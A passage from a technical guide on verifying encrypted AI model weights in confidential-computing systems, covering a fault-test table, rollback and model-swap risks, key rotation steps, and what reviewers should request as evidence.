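| Reordered or missing chunks | Tag failure (3) | Digest mismatch (2) | Tag failure (3) | Digest mismatch (2) |
| Version 6 under K1 | Nothing | Refused key (1) | Digest mismatch (4) | Refused key (1) |
| Another model under K1 | Nothing | Refused key (1) | Digest mismatch (4) | Refused key (1) |
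| Altered weights that a key holder re-encrypted | Nothing | Refused key (1) | Digest mismatch (4) | Refused key (1) |
| Version 6 put on the disk after the check | Nothing | Digest mismatch (2), or nothing if the loader rereads without checking | Digest mismatch (4), or nothing if the loader rereads without checking | Digest mismatch (2 or 4), or nothing if the loader rereads without checking |
| Wrong key for an ordinary file | Tag failure (3) | Tag failure (3) | Tag failure (3) | Tag failure (3) |
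| Second key for a file built to open under two | Nothing | Nothing | Digest mismatch (4) | Digest mismatch (4) |
| Loader that the operator edited to skip a check | Refused key (1) | Refused key (1) | Refused key (1) | Refused key (1) |
| Approved loader that skips a check because of a bug | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Digest mismatch at the check that still runs (2 or 4) |

The key-only policy misses six faults. In four of them, someone supplies a different file that is valid under K1, and tags can't detect the substitution. If the file included a key commitment, every policy would catch the second key before step 2.

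Checking the ciphertext digest usually catches a wrong file before the broker releases K1. If the operator supplies the correct list with the wrong chunks, the broker releases K1 and the loader stops at the first chunk. The plaintext digest is always checked later. If a thief altered only the last layer of the model, the loader may copy more than 100 GiB to the GPU before it finds the altered chunk.

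The last row assumes that the buggy loader reads the nonce prefix from the file on disk. If it used the prefix from the checked list, version 6 would fail its tag checks. A key holder could still get another model past those checks by encrypting it with the same prefix.

An engineer can't always tell the cause of a failure from the error. GCM gives the same error for a damaged chunk, a wrong key and a wrong version label. Decrypting a few more chunks helps, because a wrong key makes them all fail, while damage usually affects only some. Tinfoil explains that in systems that use dm-verity, a digest mismatch reaches the inference server as an I/O error from the kernel. This can look like a failing drive, so the engineer should check the kernel log.

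### Making the test files

These faults are easy to produce, but a careless test can fail for the wrong reason. Each encrypted chunk is 4,194,320 bytes including its tag, so chunk n starts at byte 39 + 4,194,320 × n, counting from zero. The tester should swap whole chunks together with their tags. To test for missing chunks, the tester should cut the file at a chunk boundary, because a file that ends mid-chunk fails because of its length even if the loader ignores the last-chunk flag.

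The tester should flip a bit in the first chunk, a middle chunk, the last chunk and a tag. When several processes load the model, each checks only its own part, so a bug may affect only one of them.

The swapped-in model should be a fine-tune of the same base model. A model with a different architecture would probably fail to load because its tensors have the wrong shapes, and the tester might wrongly credit the policy for the rejection. The tester should also check that the original file loads, because otherwise a loader that rejects everything would pass every test.

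NVIDIA recommends preparing a sample key and model that aren't sensitive, along with the expected logs and errors. A company can then test swapped, stale and altered weights without risking its real ones. The tests should use the production build of the loader, with the same measurement, because results from a special test build are weak evidence of how the program customers use will behave.

### Rollback to an older version

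Suppose version 6 has a backdoor, which the company removed in version 7. The operator kept the old file and can restart customer A's machine at any time. It does so and puts version 6 where the loader looks for weights. The broker verifies that an approved loader is running on approved hardware and releases K1. The loader reads the nonce prefix from version 6's header and finds 32,768 valid tags, because the company encrypted this file under K1. Customer A's prompts now go to the model with the backdoor, and no log shows an error.

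The tags on an old snapshot remain valid, so restoring old weights can bring back a backdoor. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk as one reason for building a new storage system for confidential virtual machines.

Restarts make rollback easier because a TEE loses the values in its protected memory when it shuts down. Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing*, therefore distinguish attacks on a running TEE from attacks while it is off. A running TEE can compare what it reads with those values. While it is off, an attacker can restore an earlier copy of a disk protected by dm-integrity, including its tags. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a paper on defending TEEs against rollback, also finds that encryption and hash checks protect a disk while the host is online but leave it open to rollback once the host goes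 offline.

Storing a version number next to the weights isn't enough to detect stale ones. Trail of Bits' *A trail of flipping bits* (2023) points out that an enclave without persistent memory can't determine which version is the latest. A trusted party outside the TEE has to keep a record of it.

ShieldFS, a filesystem by Giantsidi and colleagues, keeps a cryptographic commitment to the current state of the disk in a registry that runs in other TEEs. The commitment takes up a few hundred bytes per filesystem. After a restart, ShieldFS fetches it, compares it with the disk and stops if they don't match. The registry must record a new commitment each time an application asks to make its writes durable, which takes about 0.68 milliseconds. Sommer and colleagues instead use an external counter and update it in batches. A crash can lose the latest batch, but old data can't pass as current.

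Model weights need a much simpler mechanism because they change only when the company releases a new version, and the company decides which version is current. A digest in the release policy works like ShieldFS's commitment, but the broker needs to check it only once per start.

### Two models under one data key

Suppose the company also fine-tuned the same base model on customer B's internal documents, and encrypted the result under K1 to avoid managing another key. If the operator hosting both customers swaps the two files, customer A's loader decrypts customer B's model and every authentication tag verifies. A's users can then query a model that may have memorized B's documents.

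The tags can't prevent this swap because they don't include the model's name. The two files are probably the same size, since both models have the same number of weights. The swap could also happen by accident if a script mounts the wrong folder.

A customer might notice a large change in the answers. A cheaper fine-tune of the same base could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Three fixes

The company can encrypt each version of each model with its own data key. If the broker sends version 7's key and the operator supplies version 6, the first tag check fails. But if the loader requests whichever key the file names, this protection also depends on the company revoking old keys on time, so that the broker refuses to release them.

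Version numbers in the associated data add almost no overhead. If the associated data also includes the model's name, as in "private checkpoint, version 7", it prevents both rollback and swaps between models, as long as the loader doesn't take the expected value from the operator.

Neither fix stops someone who has the current key, because that person can encrypt any model with the right label. Removing old digests from the policy does stop them, because the loader then accepts only the digests that remain, but this fails if someone forgets to remove one.

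Samsung Knox's *securing ml models* describes a shipped design for phones that combines several of these protections. The packaging tool generates a random root key for each model and derives two keys from it. One encrypts the model in blocks, with each block's index in the associated data. The other authenticates a record containing the model's identifier and version. This prevents anyone without the keys from attaching one model's record to another model. An old file still has a valid record with its old version number, so a device also needs a trusted minimum version to prevent rollback.

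### Replacing version 7 with version 8

When the company releases version 8, it should create a new data key for customer A, which the example calls K3. It can then make the change in four steps:

1. Publish the new manifest. The company encrypts version 8 under K3, decrypts the result to check it, signs the manifest and delivers the file to customer A's operator.
2. Accept both versions for a set period, such as 14 days. The broker and customer A's software add version 8 to their accepted lists, and the operator restarts the machines a few at a time.
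3. Retire the old digest. The broker and customer A's software remove version 7.
4. Revoke the old key. The company disables K1 at its key service, tries to start version 7 to confirm that it fails, and deletes the old file from its own storage.

If the company does step 2 before step 1, the broker may release K3 for a model that has no signed manifest yet. Customer A's software then can't match the new digest to a signed manifest, so it either stops sending prompts or, if someone has turned the check off to avoid an outage, sends them to a model it can't identify.

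Reversing steps 2 and 3 leaves a period in which the policy accepts neither version. Machines already running keep working, so the problem may go unnoticed until one crashes and can't restart.

If the company revokes K1 before it retires the digest, a machine that restarts with version 7 gets a key error even though the policy still lists version 7 as approved. The system fails safely, but an engineer may think the key service is broken and restore K1. If the company retires the digest and never revokes K1, the operator may still be able to get the key through an old approved loader that doesn't check digests.

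During the overlap, the operator can run versions 7 and 8 side by side and choose which customers get the older one. Customers can detect this only if they check the digest on every new connection. The overlap should therefore be just long enough for all the machines to restart.

Tinfoil's instructions for updating weights follow a similar order. The owner prepares the new weights, replaces the root hash in the configuration, releases and deploys the new version, and only then deletes the old files. The tool won't delete a model while any instance's configuration on that host still refers to it.

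If version 8 is worse, the company can go back to version 7 while the policy accepts both. Once the policy stops accepting version 7, the company should package the old weights as version 9, with a new key and manifest. This keeps version numbers increasing, so a loader that enforces a minimum version still works. The plaintext digest may match version 7's, which is harmless because the company has approved those weights again.

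If version 7 has a dangerous flaw, the company should change the order, revoking K1 immediately and accepting an outage. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires a record of who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how the company will approve recovery. Revoking the key doesn't affect machines that have already loaded the weights, so the company also has to shut those down or rely on a design that makes them renew their permission.

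### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who wants to know whether the policy works should ask for evidence of what happened when it failed. The company should provide:

- Results for every row of the fault table, from the CPU and GPU models that it uses in production. These should include the signed attestation reports, because a test with made-up certificates doesn't show that the broker can check real ones.
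- The loader's source code and build instructions. The reviewer should rebuild it and get the same measurement that the broker accepts, and then check where the loader gets the expected digest, which copy of the data it hashes, and what it does after a mismatch.
- The broker's list of accepted loaders, digests and keys, with the date on which it retired each old one and the names of the people who can edit the list.
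- Logs from the failed starts, showing that the loader stopped and that a test client couldn't get an answer.
- Loading times with all the checks turned on.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends recording the machine's identity, the image version, the measurement, the policy version, the decision and the reason for any failure. These fields describe the key release. Under a plaintext policy, the broker releases K1 before the loader detects the wrong model, so the broker's log shows a success. The loader's log records the refusal, but it often passes through the operator. The loader should therefore sign its failure record or send it to the broker over their protected channel.

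The company should also log the ciphertext digest, which is safe to disclose. For a private model, it should record the salted commitment instead of H(W). NVIDIA similarly advises keeping confidential model names out of these logs.

A test client matters because a loader can record a mismatch and continue loading. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires its negative tests to "fail closed", meaning the service must not run when a check fails. For weights, the reviewer should confirm that the service never reported itself ready and that the client's request failed.

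An engineer under pressure to restart a service quickly may be tempted to turn off a check that slows loading. Sommer and colleagues measured disk reads in a confidential virtual machine at 6.56 GB per second without protection and 2.53 GB per second with dm-verity. At those speeds, the example checkpoint would take 21 seconds to read without the check and 54 seconds with it. That is a larger slowdown than the 80% Tinfoil measured on its own hardware, so the company should test its own machines.

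### Faults that no digest policy catches

A digest policy accepts harmful weights if the company approved them. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the manifest, both digests and every copy of the model will still match. An employee who can sign manifests could also deliberately approve the wrong model. The company can reduce these risks by testing the weights before signing them and requiring a second person to approve each release. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls against organized cybercrime and insiders, which suggests how much protection weights need beyond a digest.

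A leaking loader can also pass every row of the table, because it could check both digests correctly and then send K1 to an outside server. NVIDIA says that confidential computing doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code, or against an application that logs its users' prompts. Reviewing the source code is the main defense. The company can also limit which servers the TEE may contact, but the TEE has to enforce this limit itself because the operator controls the network outside.

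Finally, the digests can be trusted only if the TEE is secure. An operator who has extracted the hardware's signing key can forge a report with the right digests and obtain K1. Attacks on memory can also change the weights after the loader has checked them, and a hash that the loader calculates at startup wouldn't detect the change. Giantsidi and colleagues' design doesn't cover Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory.
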